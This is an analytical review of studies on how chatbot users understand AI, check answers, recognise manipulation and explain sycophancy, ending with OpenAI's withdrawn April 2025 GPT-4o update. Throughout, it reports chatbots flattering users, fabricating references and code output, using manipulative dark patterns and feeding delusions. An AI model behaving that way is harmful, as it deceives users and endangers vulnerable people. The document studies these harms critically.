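A more recent survey, *How do people think AI works?* (2026), suggests that the belief is common. In it, 45% of respondents thought that AI looks up the exact answer in a database, and 21% thought it follows a script. Only 28% chose the answer counted as correct, that AI uses learned patterns to guess which words should come next. Some respondents may have had in mind a chatbot that searches the web before it answers, which the correct option doesn't fully describe. Even so, searching and then writing a new summary differs from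 looking up a stored answer.

Many chatbots search the web for some questions and answer others from what the model learned in training, so a user can be right about how a chatbot produced one answer and wrong about the next. Someone who assumes the chatbot always searches will think it looked up a date that it may have guessed.

### Five meanings of "popular"

Seymour and colleagues asked the students how Copilot decided what to include. Most said that it chose whatever was popular, but they meant different things by this:

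- the top results in a search engine
- the web pages with the most visits
- the statements that appeared most often across all the sources
- the answers that earlier users had liked
- for places and events, the ones nearby

These meanings give a user different reasons to trust an answer. If a claim about honey appears in everything written about honey, as one student assumed, that is some evidence for it. A large number of clicks is much weaker evidence that a page is accurate. So two students could agree that Copilot picks popular information but trust it to different degrees, though the researchers did not test whether students' trust differed in this way.

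The students generally expected the results to come from authoritative sources, but on reflection they were less sure that Copilot could recognise such sources. One student wondered how an AI would know whether a link was reputable.

They also applied their suspicions of search engines and social media to Copilot. When a result seemed odd, some wondered whether an advertiser had paid for it. They were more relaxed about links to Microsoft's own sites, which one student described as basic business. One student who asked about current events thought that Copilot had an opinion about a public figure but was not allowed to express it, and so slipped in an article that did. The choice of article may have favoured one side, but that is not evidence of a suppressed opinion, because any news article a search turns up may have a political slant.

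### From a search message to a misplaced check

The theory that a chatbot searches and summarises can lead people to check its answers in the wrong place. Interviews outside universities show several of the steps that lead to this mistake. The Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI), a research organisation, interviewed 27 adults in the United States and 26 in India who used chatbots at least once a week and followed the news. According to CNTI's *About This Study*, participants shared their screens for part of the hour-long interview and talked through what they were doing. CNTI deliberately chose a varied sample, so the interviews cannot show how common a habit is, but they do show that the London students' habits are not limited to students.

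Users start with what they see on the screen: when a message about searching appears, followed by an answer with links, they infer that the chatbot has read the linked pages. According to CNTI's *Where Information Comes From*, published in January 2026, interviewees often assumed that chatbots had "read" and "understood" their sources, and therefore that the answers reflected those sources accurately. One Indian interviewee called chatbots "nothing but a library".

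Because of this assumption, some interviewees told the chatbot to use only "verified" or "evidence-based" references, or to give "proof-based answers". These instructions may change which sources the chatbot cites, but the chatbot can still misreport them.

As a last step, many of CNTI's interviewees checked the answer by looking through the list of sources or hovering over the links, and judged it by the names of the sites, but few opened the pages. One American felt no need to check because it was always possible. The London students trusted citations on factual matters whatever site they led to, and one said that opening the cited page would waste time if the answer already contained the information.

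One student asked Copilot about the drawbacks of cooking with thyme and got an answer with several links. The student thought that addresses ending in ".org" or "org.uk" were usually more legitimate, opened one, and was reassured to see that it came from part of Britain's National Health Service. The interviewer then asked what the page was about. It advertised a course called "Sage and Thyme", which teaches people to talk with someone in distress. The student still thought the answer was correct, because excessive bleeding sounded like a plausible drawback of thyme, but began to have doubts.

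Seymour and colleagues reviewed Copilot's answers and found that faulty citations looked just as plausible as errors in the text. A citation is therefore weak evidence until someone opens it. Copilot may have become better at citing since the study, but a user who never opens the links would not notice.

Students who wanted more certainty often turned to Google, which was an odd choice given their theory that Copilot had taken its answer from a search engine. If a web page is wrong and the chatbot summarises it faithfully, a second search may bring up the same page, or others that repeat the mistake, and seem to confirm the answer. A search is more useful when the chatbot has invented something or misread a page, though the quickest way to discover a misreading is to open the cited page. Copilot also searched Bing while many students used Google, so the results would not have been identical.

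The most common check among CNTI's interviewees was comparing the answers of two chatbots, which has a similar weakness. Both chatbots may find the same pages or have learned the same error in training. The comparison can still expose a guess, because two chatbots are less likely to make up the same date.

CNTI's interviewees mostly checked an answer when it contradicted what they already believed or when a mistake would have serious consequences. Checking when the stakes are high makes sense, but relying on contradiction to prompt a check leaves them poorly protected against sycophancy, because they have no reason to check an answer that wrongly agrees with them.

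People may also check less than they say. In *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is*, Viana, Erickson and colleagues (2026) interviewed 36 graduate students at a large American university, and 31 described checking answers against something other than a language model. The London students also said that anything with real consequences needed checking, but they often left the links unopened while the researchers watched. The London tasks had little at stake, which may explain part of the difference.

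Another problem is that interviews and focus groups rely on memory. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) analysed about 140,000 prompts from 52 people's chat histories and found that people were often unaware of how much they treated chatbots as all-knowing authorities on personal questions, such as whether to quit a job. If people misjudge that habit, they may also misjudge how often they check facts.

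### The company behind the chatbot

A user's theory of a chatbot may or may not include the company that runs it. In *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 21 people across the United States, aged 18 to 62 and with a wide range of jobs, to book a hotel with two chatbots and then draw where their information went. The chatbots were Google's Gemini, which found hotels through another Google service, and OpenAI's ChatGPT, which used the travel company Expedia. The researchers supplied the prompts and false personal details, and stopped each booking before it went through. Some interviews took place before Google renamed Bard to Gemini in early 2024, and both chatbots have changed since.

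Wang and colleagues found four mental models of Gemini, which they named after the role of the chatbot.

| Mental model | Role of the chatbot | People who held it for Gemini | Trust in Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key Player | Handles the booking itself and exchanges data with Google | 4 | Does not extend to Gemini |
| Medium | Passes information to Google, which arranges the booking | 4 | Extends to Gemini, although the two are separate |
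| Representation | Is the same thing as Google | 4 | Extends to Gemini, because the two are one |
| Agent | Deals directly with the hotel service | 9 | Google does not appear in the picture |

The same mental model could make people more or less trusting. Two people saw Gemini and Google as the same entity. One was fairly comfortable giving Gemini payment details because Google was familiar, while the other refused because of Google's record on privacy.

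For ChatGPT, all 21 participants held the Agent model and left OpenAI out of the exchange. They also trusted ChatGPT more than Gemini and had fewer concerns about it. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the simpler mental model, but the two chatbots also differed in other ways. Google was well known and had a reputation for collecting data, while Expedia was a well-known booking company whose reputation may have increased trust in ChatGPT. A study with only one chatbot of each kind cannot separate these explanations.

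Wang and colleagues asked about personal data, not flattery or false answers, but their findings suggest that some users may not think of the company at all when a chatbot misleads them. Seymour and colleagues saw something similar in the London students, who said nothing to suggest that they viewed Microsoft and OpenAI differently, even though they had long used Microsoft's software and had no comparable history with OpenAI. The students were looking up ingredients and restaurants, whereas the people in the hotel study had to decide whom to trust with a credit card number, which makes the company harder to ignore.

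### Holding two pictures at once

Interviews that Viana and colleagues conducted between May and September 2025 suggest that many users hold two incompatible pictures of a chatbot and switch between them, even after long use. Of the 36 graduate students interviewed, 28 described the chatbot as a tool, 25 described it in human terms, and 20 moved between the two views.

One doctoral student called the model "just a mathematical framework" that could not be trusted. In the same interview, the student referred to it as "he" and reported thanking it and saying "please", despite knowing that courtesy did not improve the answers. When the student asked for a recipe that used only the food in the kitchen, the chatbot suggested extra ingredients three times in a row, so the student began to write more specific requests and was sometimes rude.

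Viana and colleagues argue that switching between seeing a chatbot as a tool and seeing it as a person lets people keep trusting it despite its repeated failures. A student who compared ChatGPT to a calculator could defend using it in academic work, while someone who thinks of it as a person can forgive a mistake. Designing a chatbot to promote only one of these views might therefore make it harder for users to tolerate the technology's flaws.

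Some of this has a simpler explanation. A person who says "please" to a machine may only be acting out of habit, and CNTI noted that some of its interviewees used words such as "thinking" as shorthand. The student who thanked the model knew it was a machine. This fits Natale's account of banal deception, in which people go along with an illusion they can see through.

The interviews also give reason to doubt that trust survived. Twenty-five of the 36 students described losing trust, and 22 had stopped using chatbots for particular tasks. One stopped asking for research papers after receiving too many invented ones. People can also keep using a tool they distrust because it saves time, a reason 29 students gave, or because their work seems to demand it, which 17 mentioned. CNTI's interviewees also kept using chatbots after receiving wrong answers, and often responded by gently correcting the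 chatbot.

A striking failure can change both a user's theory of the chatbot and how they use it. One doctoral student relied heavily on ChatGPT to write code for statistics, until a graph stayed the same no matter what data went into it. The code contained a function that made up the output. The student thought the AI had generated what "it knew I wanted" to see. Viana and colleagues describe the function as a hallucination, while the student's explanation is closer to sycophancy. We can't tell from the interview which is right, but either is a good reason to inspect the code. The student now tries documentation and other websites first and uses the chatbot as a last resort.

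Users' experience may affect how they interpret a strange reply. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) summarises research by Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro in which people with a background in computer science or long experience of language models regarded a chatbot's nonsense as an error and carried on. Novices thought the chatbot was acting of its own accord, which they found uncanny, and some of that unease grew into a fear of AI in general.

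## What users count as deception, and whom they blame: surveys and scenario interviews

Users can disagree about whether a false answer is an error or an attempt to mislead. Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems*, asked 220 ChatGPT users in Britain and the United States what kinds of misleading replies they had received, what they did afterwards and who was responsible. Because the survey recruited only people who said ChatGPT had already given them deceptive replies, it cannot show how many users feel deceived, but it gives some idea of what those users count as deception.

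### Short answers and old news

Participants chose from a list of deceptive replies that the researchers had drawn up, and could add their own.

| Kind of reply | Share of participants who had met it |
|---|---|
| Over-simplified | 53.6% |
| Outdated | 47.3% |
| Factually inaccurate | 39.5% |
| Misleading in what it implied | 26.8% |
| Fabricated | 16.4% |

The article's text gives 42.3% for outdated information, but its chart shows 104 of 220 people, which is 47.3%. The ranking is the same with either figure. Half of the participants had received misleading replies while doing research, 30% in education and 18% when asking about health.

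The most common complaint was about over-simplification, not false statements. A simplified answer can mislead, for instance by omitting the exceptions to a rule. But one of the 12 people Zhan and colleagues later interviewed described replies that contained just a yes or no, or very little information, which is unhelpful but not necessarily misleading. Because the researchers had put over-simplification on a list of deceptive replies, some people may have ticked it without feeling deceived.

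The high figure for outdated information probably reflects the age of the study. The interviews took place in January and February 2024, and one interviewee said ChatGPT had no information from after 2021. A chatbot that searches the web can find newer information, so this complaint may be less common now.

Interviewees also described partly correct replies, a problem missing from the list. A marketing manager asked for the leading thinkers in marketing and got a mix of real and invented people. Interviewees found such replies especially hard to judge. A solicitor who checked almost every answer still admitted to trusting ChatGPT on unfamiliar subjects.

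### More cautious, and sometimes more trusting

After a misleading reply, 54.1% of the survey participants kept using ChatGPT, 38.6% used it less and 7.3% decided to stop. The last figure may be too low because the survey excluded anyone who had not used ChatGPT in the previous six months, including people who had already quit by then.

Most of the interviewees became more careful. Eight of the 12 used ChatGPT less for the kind of task it had got wrong, and nine checked an answer more thoroughly when more depended on it. Three carried on as before because they gave it only simple tasks, where they could easily spot a mistake.

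Four interviewees trusted ChatGPT less after noticing errors, but others came to trust it more as they found uses for it. A university lecturer started with a low opinion of ChatGPT and began checking its answers after catching a mistake, yet ended up trusting it more than she had at first. Trust and checking are compatible, because a user can rely on a chatbot to draft a text while checking every reference in it. Half of the interviewees said their trust depended on the subject and was higher, for example, for language tasks than for politics.

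That resembles calibrated trust, but Zhan and colleagues did not test whether people trusted ChatGPT on the tasks it did well. Usefulness is also a poor guide to accuracy, because a user who saves an hour with a chatbot may not know whether its answer is right.

In the survey, the strongest statistical link was between finding ChatGPT worth talking to and continuing to use it. Zhan and colleagues also report that women and people with less knowledge of language models were more likely to cut back on using it. These two results are shaky because both narrowly miss the stricter cutoff the researchers set to account for multiple comparisons. The knowledge ratings are also doubtful, because participants rated themselves and many interviewees could not accurately explain how ChatGPT worked or why it misled them.

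Six of the 12 interviewees offered a theory of why ChatGPT gives misleading answers. Three thought it tries to produce something that sounds right regardless of the facts, which is close to the explanation by Kalai and colleagues. An engineer thought ChatGPT misread words in the prompt, and a student suspected errors in the training data. The others found the behaviour strange and did not know the cause.

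Most interviewees had tried to correct ChatGPT. Some told it that it was wrong, while others gave it examples or pasted an error message. Five saw no improvement, and the four who did had all given specific instructions. The interviewees were recalling a few conversations with an old model, so this is weak evidence that specific instructions work.

### Eleven pairs of replies

A survey about past deception misses whatever people failed to notice. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, addressed this by showing people manipulative replies and checking whether they noticed the manipulation. The researchers defined 11 kinds of LLM dark pattern, using earlier studies and 482 reported incidents. For each kind, they wrote a scenario in which a chatbot answers a user's request with either a manipulative or a neutral reply.

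Shi and colleagues then interviewed 34 regular chatbot users over Zoom. The recruitment advertisement did not mention manipulation. Participants read both replies, in random order, and said whether anything in them felt manipulative or deceptive. The researchers counted a pattern as recognised if the participant found the manipulative reply manipulative and could explain how. They give exact counts for six of the patterns.

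| Pattern | What the manipulative reply did | People who recognised it |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated intimacy | Played a Disney princess and became sexual with a 14-year-old | 31 of 34 (91%) |
| Brand favouritism | Recommended Amazon products to someone asking what colour of light helps sleep | 31 of 34 (91%) |
| Simulated authority | Posed as a licensed mental health counsellor | 29 of 34 (85%) |
| Interaction padding | Gave a long answer about a simple programming bug | 19 of 34 (56%) |
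| Excessive flattery | Estimated the user's IQ at 130–140 | 17 of 34 (50%) |
| Opaque training sources | Summarised an article from behind a paywall | 15 of 34 (44%) |

Half of the participants missed the flattery, whereas people who complain about flattery on Reddit have already noticed it. But each pattern appeared in only one scenario, so the percentages depend heavily on the examples. Almost anyone would object to a chatbot that talks to a child about sex, and more people might miss a companion chatbot that made an adult feel guilty for logging off. Someone reading a summary also has little chance of telling from the text where the model got its information.

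The participants were all between 18 and 29, and many studied or worked in computing. Older people or people who rarely use chatbots might notice different things.

### Two totals that do not match

Shi and colleagues report that participants recognised the manipulation in 310 of 374 cases (82.9%). They also report that the average participant recognised about 7.5 of the 11 patterns (68%), which would be about 255 of the 374 cases.

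The larger total of 310 recognitions cannot come from people's first answers. The six patterns in the table account for 142, which leaves 168 for the other five. The most that 34 people could recognise across five patterns is 170, so nearly everyone would have had to recognise all five. Yet several people saw nothing wrong with a reply that praised a user for stopping their medication.

The paper does not explain the difference, but the interview procedure suggests a reason. When a participant found neither reply manipulative, the interviewer defined the pattern and then asked which reply they preferred. Some people probably changed their minds on hearing the definition, and the researchers may have included them in the 310. Other numbers in the paper support this inference. In the counts of which reply people preferred, 25 people had recognised the flattery and 19 the opaque training sources,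 up from 17 and 15.

If the inference is right, 68% is the better estimate of what people noticed without help. The rate is probably lower in everyday use, because the interviewer asked participants to look for manipulation and showed them a neutral reply next to the manipulative one. One woman found the praise for stopping medication heart-warming until she read the more responsible reply, and then felt deceived. Chatbot users rarely have a second reply to compare, so experiments in which people talk to a flattering chatbot without being warned are a stricter test of whether they notice manipulation.

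### What gave the manipulation away

People noticed manipulation most easily when a reply broke a social rule, as the false counsellor's did, or seemed to serve a political or commercial agenda. They also became suspicious when the chatbot wasted their time, claimed expertise it lacked, pried into their private lives or agreed with everything without giving reasons.

Past experience with chatbots helped some participants recognise deceptive patterns. One suspected a list of academic references because ChatGPT had often given her links that did not match their descriptions. Another distrusted the sleep advice because a chatbot had previously given them random Amazon links. Self-rated knowledge of AI had no clear connection with how many patterns a person recognised, although a group of 34 is too small to rule out a moderate connection.

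People missed manipulation mostly because they took it for normal chatbot behaviour. They expected an assistant to be nice, so they read lavish compliments as politeness. Some were concentrating on the task, and some trusted the chatbot's judgement over their own. Others knew too little about the subject, such as US election rules, to tell whether a reply was slanted.

### Noticing it and liking it anyway

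Participants still preferred the manipulative reply in 18.4% of the cases where Shi and colleagues counted the manipulation as recognised. One woman did not entirely believe the IQ estimate but wanted a definite number. A man said he liked free summaries of paywalled articles even though they might be bad for society. Another participant thought chatbots tell people what they want to hear, and described this as "manipulating you, just not in a bad way". He was roughly right about flattery, but he had no reason to ask for anything different because he didn't think it was bad.

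Most participants objected to the manipulation once they saw it. Some planned to change their prompts, for example by telling the chatbot that they did not want to buy anything or by asking for facts without promotion or flattery. Others thought users could do nothing except stop using the product.

The flattery scenario gives some reason to doubt that such prompts work. The imaginary user had asked the chatbot to be honest and not to flatter, and it still put the user's IQ in the top 1–2% of the population. Shi and colleagues wrote this reply based on a real incident, so it shows that the instruction can fail but not how often. The participants were also only saying what they would do in imaginary conversations, and they may not do it in real ones, as the London students' unopened links suggest.

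Some participants thought the chatbot gave manipulative replies because it was trying to persuade them, while others said it was only predicting text. A third group agreed that it had no inner life but described it as if it cared or felt disappointed. Viana and colleagues found the same mix of views among graduate students.

Shi and colleagues argue that these theories affect how easily a chatbot can manipulate someone. A user who sees the chatbot as an agent may trust it as they would a person. One who sees only text prediction may be harder to persuade but may overlook subtle manipulation, because they see no reason for a text predictor to manipulate anyone. This is plausible, but the researchers did not compare how many patterns the groups recognised. Their interviews also contain evidence for the opposite effect, since participants often became suspicious when they thought a reply had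 an agenda. The kind of agent a user imagines may matter more than whether they imagine one at all, since people are usually more careful with a salesperson than with a friend.

### Company, model or user

In the survey by Zhan and colleagues, 50.5% of participants held ChatGPT's designers or creators responsible for its misleading replies. Another 21.4% blamed ChatGPT itself, and 10% thought users should be accountable.

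Shi and colleagues found that blame depended on what the chatbot had done. For the false counsellor, 22 people blamed the company, eight blamed the model, two blamed the user and two blamed nobody. For the reply with dubious academic references, 13 blamed the model, 11 the company and two the user. In the flattery scenario, six people blamed the user, and one of them complained that users "just blindly trust" the chatbot.

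This may be because people ask whether anyone could have wanted the result. A false licence would look to them like somebody's decision, and an invented reference like a malfunction. Shi and colleagues similarly report that people who saw a reply as deceptive often attributed it to deliberate design, whereas those who saw it as normal more often held the model or the user responsible.

The distinction between company and model is less clear than these answers suggest, because developers' choices in training and testing affect invented references as well as flattery. Blaming the model can therefore understate the company's responsibility. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) compares this to talking about a self-driving car's "poor judgment" after a crash, when the responsibility lies with its developers or operators, and warns that companies could blame their AI "agent"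 in the same way. A disclaimer may have a similar effect; one participant in the scenario study thought it put the company "in a grey area".

Many people hold the makers responsible without believing that anyone meant to deceive them. Zhan and colleagues interviewed 12 people, nine of whom said that ChatGPT could not deceive intentionally because it has no consciousness. One of them, an engineer, attributed its false answers to incompetence and lack of knowledge. Yet eight of the 12 held the developers responsible, and five held the company that runs the service responsible. In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of how chatbots should apologise, participants likewise distinguished between the code, the programmer and the company's stakeholders. When a chatbot writes "I made a mistake", it is unclear which of these is at fault.

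Four of the 12 interviewees held users partly responsible. One, a chef, thought nothing was wrong with the machine and blamed her own lack of knowledge, much as the London students blamed their prompts.

### Looking back on harmful use

The participants in the scenario study had nothing at stake, but the nine people interviewed for *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals* (Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues, 2026) said that intense chatbot use had led them to lose touch with reality. The researchers, most of them at Stanford University, found them through an online community for people who had had such an experience. They began the interviews in November 2025 and had spoken to 15 people by April 2026, but have published results only for the first nine.

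Many of the nine had started with practical tasks and moved on to emotional support, role-play or long collaborations on ambitious theories in subjects such as quantum physics, cryptography and philosophy. The chatbot praised their ideas, and some came to treat it as an intellectual authority. Several also changed their mental model of AI and decided that the system was sentient or alive.

Some participants acted on the chatbot's encouragement by publicising their work, contacting outsiders or trying to obtain patents, and some rejected their families' concerns. Participants lost sleep and money, and their relationships suffered. Believing the chatbot affected far more than how they prompted it, although nine interviews cannot separate the effect of people's theories from the effects of the chatbot's flattery or their existing problems.

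Looking back, participants often described what had happened as flattery. The team's poster, *Understanding Lived Experiences During Maladaptive Human-Chatbot Interactions* (2026), quotes one description of the chatbot as "planting seeds of grandiosity" and another of it playing on the wish for discovery, visibility and validation. In other comments, participants blamed themselves, for example by saying "I was just wrong". The phrase "planting seeds" still suggests that the chatbot acted deliberately, though it may be only a figure of speech.

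Participants may have formed these explanations long after the events, and with other people's help. Michigan Public (2026), a public broadcaster, reports that early members of the Human Line Project, a support group, spent much of their time rereading chatbot transcripts and learning how language models work. Transcripts are better evidence than memory because they preserve what the chatbot wrote. But people who study them together may also settle on a shared explanation, which interviewers cannot later separate from what each person thought at the time.

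People's accounts of their own experiences may also omit important parts. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 reports of harm that the Human Line Project had collected through its website. Of these, 95 came from the people affected and 90 from others, such as relatives, partners and friends. Loss of insight, the inability to recognise one's beliefs as part of an illness, was 37.9 percentage points more common in the reports by others. Morrin and colleagues suggest that the people affected may not have recognised the problem in themselves, but also that others may have reported more severe cases.

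Clinicians judged that 102 of the 185 reports described delusions, and 47 of those 102 mentioned a belief that the AI was conscious. The form for relatives and friends asked about this belief directly, which may have raised the number. All the reports came from people who chose to report harm, so the data can't show how common such beliefs are among chatbot users or whether chatbots caused the delusions.

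One of the people Yang and colleagues interviewed was unwilling to give up chatbots after the experience because they made work so much more productive. At least one interviewee had also tried to get the chatbot to help analyse the spiral.

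## What users on Reddit say about flattery, and how far they are right

Chatbot users on Reddit explain flattery to one another with no interviewer to steer them. For *AI Sycophancy*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) searched r/ChatGPT, a community of 11.2 million members with no connection to OpenAI, for words associated with flattery. They collected 3,600 posts and 140,416 comments that 54,014 people wrote between July and December 2025. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model that August, so the complaints concern at least two models, both now old.

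The researchers looked for recurring themes in the discussions and used word lists to estimate how common each theme was. They paraphrased the comments so nobody could trace the writers. A shorter version of the paper, *LLM Sycophancy* (2026), appeared in the proceedings of a Canadian AI conference. Its abstract has the same main findings but no percentages, so the figures below come from the longer version.

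### Five explanations for flattery

| Explanation | How users argued for it |
|---|---|
| By-product of training | Human raters prefer replies that support their views, so the model learns to agree |
| Reflection of human text | People value validation above facts, and the model learned from what people wrote |
| Business decision | Flattery keeps people using the product and attracts subscribers |
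| Mirror of the user | The model reflects the user's own tone and opinions |
| Joint effect of all users | ChatGPT adapts to people who enjoy praise, and everyone else gets praise too |

One user who blamed the business compared ChatGPT to social media and thought its developers had chosen to keep people engaged even if that harmed them. Others blamed users, and one argued that contradictory messages all but force a chatbot to become a yes-man.

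What people believe about the intent behind flattery can change how they react to it. One user was sure a project would succeed because ChatGPT had praised it, but lost all motivation after coming to believe that the people-pleasing was deliberate. Indiscriminate praise is poor evidence of quality whether or not anyone planned it. But empty praise does not show that a project is bad, so the user may have gone from too much confidence to too little.

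### How users test for flattery

Many users watched for stock phrases, such as an opening "Perfect" or a closing offer of more help. Such phrases are easy to spot, but they don't show whether the advice between them is sound. Other users ran small experiments:

- **Flawed proposals.** The founder of a startup gave ChatGPT weak business ideas, and it supported all of them.
- **The opposite side.** One user wrote in the voice of someone berating another person, and ChatGPT said that this person had lashed out. The user then claimed to be that person and to have stayed calm, and ChatGPT praised the user's composure.
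- **Hints.** Another user varied the wording of a question and found that the answer leaned towards whatever the wording suggested.
- **Another chatbot.** Several users gave the same prompt to ChatGPT and to a rival such as Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. In one case the rival rejected a proposal that ChatGPT had endorsed.

The first test works because the user already knows that the idea is bad. It would be stronger if the user also submitted a good idea, since equal approval of both would show that the approval doesn't depend on quality. Role-play gives users some sense of what ChatGPT might tell someone else.

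Comparing two chatbots is less conclusive. It shows that they disagree but not which is right, and a chatbot that criticised everything would seem like the honest one. ChatGPT may also have stored information about the user that the other chatbot lacks.

Most of these reports leave out how many times the user tried the test. Replies vary by chance, and people are more likely to post dramatic results. The tests are good evidence that ChatGPT sometimes flattered people in these ways, but they don't show how often.

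### What users do about it

Many users wrote custom instructions, often based on a theory about how ChatGPT reads them. One compared it to a toddler who is told "don't do X" and hears only the X, and recommended giving it a list of acceptable opening phrases instead of forbidding praise. Another replaced "You are" with "Be" in the saved instructions and found that ChatGPT began to sound like a robot. The user reasoned that "Be" reads as a command, while "You are" describes a character.

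Other users told ChatGPT to play a critic, such as a strict instructor or a skeptical colleague, or asked it to point out their blind spots. Some had ChatGPT itself write the instructions against flattery. Another strategy was to ask neutral questions. One user advised asking about the benefits and drawbacks of bananas rather than saying that you felt ill after eating one and have read about allergic reactions, which already suggests an answer. Controlled tests are needed to find out which of these habits work.

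Some users gave up on prompts. One, who had found nothing that worked reliably with GPT-5, stopped reading the first paragraph of its replies. This avoids the compliments but not a mistaken judgement further down. Others switched to Claude, or stopped using chatbots for personal matters and used them only for practical tasks.

### What the percentages can show

The table combines shares from *AI Sycophancy* with one from *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT* (2026), Noshin and Sultana's companion paper on the same posts and comments.

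| Subject | Approximate share of the discussion |
|---|---|
| Positive feelings about flattery or related behaviour | 9.96% |
| Serious concerns about flattery | 9.46% |
| Custom prompts or instructions against it | 7.97% |
| Delusions | 2.56% |
| Addiction | 1.4% |
| Loss of trust | 1.29% |
| Inflated self-image | 0.26% |
| Preference training as the cause | 0.05% |

The decimals suggest more precision than the method allows. To estimate feelings, for example, the researchers used a dictionary that labels words as positive or negative. This method could count a sarcastic complaint, such as the invented comment "I love how it calls my typo visionary", as positive. The shares of positive and negative comments differ by only half a percentage point, so a few such errors could reverse their order.

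The 0.05% share is about 70 of the 144,016 posts and comments. The true share is probably higher, because word lists also miss people who use different words. Someone who wrote that ChatGPT "learned what people like to hear" would be giving the same explanation without any technical term. Noshin and colleagues give no share for the other four explanations, so their data cannot show which one is most popular.

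The search was another source of error. Its 73 terms included "flattery" and "sycophantic" but also "letter", "press" and "somewhat", which turn up in discussions of almost anything. Noshin and colleagues removed irrelevant material by hand but do not say how much, and they call their figures estimates. They describe no check like that of DeVito and colleagues, who classified about 10,000 tweets by hand before using software to count the rest. Even perfect counts would cover only people who post in one forum, whose members tend to be younger, more Western and more comfortable with technology than chatbot users in general.

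### People who value the affirmation

Some users defended ChatGPT's manner. One, who works in mental health, thought that GPT-4o did more than pay compliments, because it acknowledged how much courage it takes to ask for help. Another described using ChatGPT to get through autistic meltdowns. This user had felt worthless and at first thought ChatGPT's support was mere agreeableness. When the user mentioned it to a therapist, the therapist already had a plan for a case of domestic violence. The user believes that ChatGPT saved their life and their children's lives.

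Other users described harm. One with health anxiety complained that GPT-5 made it worse by giving them illness statistics without question. Noshin and Sultana quote someone who said a friend with existing mental health problems became psychotic after months of using ChatGPT. The friend shared long AI-written texts about alternate realities and claimed that a mutual friend was a prophet. These are one-sided anecdotes, so they can't show whether ChatGPT caused the recoveries or the breakdowns.

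Stubbornness bothered some users as much as flattery. One reported that ChatGPT kept repeating false information, sent links to a mental health crisis line during the argument, and admitted its mistake only after the user shared screenshots with Gemini to confirm the error. Noshin and Sultana describe this as blaming the user for the model's limitations. The admission is itself weak evidence of a mistake, because other users complained that ChatGPT tells them they are right whenever they push back.

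Noshin and colleagues argue that developers should make chatbots more or less agreeable depending on the subject, rather than try to eliminate sycophancy everywhere. When asked about health or safety, a chatbot would give the relevant risks before the requested information. It would also point out when a request conflicts with preferences the user stated earlier. Companies would ask new users how they want the chatbot to respond and explain how its design shapes its replies.

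Part of the disagreement arises because people use "sycophancy" for two things. LaMontagne's MIT article, also titled *AI Sycophancy*, describes researchers who separate verbal sycophancy (flattery and reassurance) from numerical sycophancy (answers that move away from the facts towards the user's beliefs). A chatbot can be kind to someone in distress without confirming a false belief, and much of what the Reddit users valued seems to have been that kindness.

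The harder cases are those where support means taking someone's side. Noshin and Sultana quote a user who told ChatGPT about a conflict with a colleague. ChatGPT replied that the colleague had been disrespectful and praised the user's bravery, but the user later decided they had read too much into the situation. As in the conversation about domestic violence, ChatGPT had only one person's account and supported it. Warranted agreement is not sycophancy, but one account is often not enough to establish whether agreement is warranted. Adjusting the chatbot's manner to the subject would not solve this, because both conversations were about personal conflict. Noshin and colleagues also report that other users consider isolated people and those with mental health problems, who often value the affirmation most, to be most at risk of dependence.

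### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best evidence for judging the five explanations comes from an update that OpenAI withdrew within days. The company began releasing a new version of GPT-4o on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. Users soon complained of absurd praise. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that one user mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

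In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It gave more detail on May 2 in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with changes involving memory and newer data. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and did not estimate each change's contribution.

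Before the release, OpenAI had run an A/B test, giving the update to some users while others kept the old version. Those who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks did not include a specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the users' response and later called this the wrong decision.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries, reporters for *The New York Times*, interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four said that the version OpenAI chose, known internally as HH, had made people more likely to come back every day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had warned that HH was too keen to validate users and keep conversations going. OpenAI described the responses of the earlier version it restored as more balanced, but chief executive Sam Altman wrote that "the last couple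 of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and the restored version was one of them. The reporters write that OpenAI did not want to go back further and lose the restored version's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

### The line about the user's vibe

One r/ChatGPT user thought the system prompt proved that OpenAI had built in the flattery on purpose. Willison (2025), a software developer and blogger, compared leaked prompts from before and after the Sunday fix. The earlier prompt told the model to adapt to the user's tone and "try to match the user's vibe". The later one told it to be honest and avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

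Willison also first thought the old line was the cause, but later added that OpenAI had confirmed it was not. The dates support OpenAI, since a leaked prompt for two other OpenAI models, which elder-plinius (2025) posted online, has almost the same line and is dated April 16, more than a week before the flattering update. The line may still have encouraged some agreement, but it cannot by itself explain a sudden change in late April. OpenAI says the new prompt quickly reduced much of the damage, which shows that an instruction can counteract flattery but does not show that the old one caused it.

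### How the five explanations hold up

The training explanation fits best. OpenAI thinks that signals based on users' approval made the model more agreeable. The r/ChatGPT users who held this view went too far in concluding that sycophancy was not a design choice, because people at OpenAI chose the signals and decided how much each would count.

The joint-effect theory is also more accurate than it may seem. The thumbs-up data came from ChatGPT's users, so people who rewarded agreeable replies helped shape the model that everyone got, though only because OpenAI trained on their ratings.

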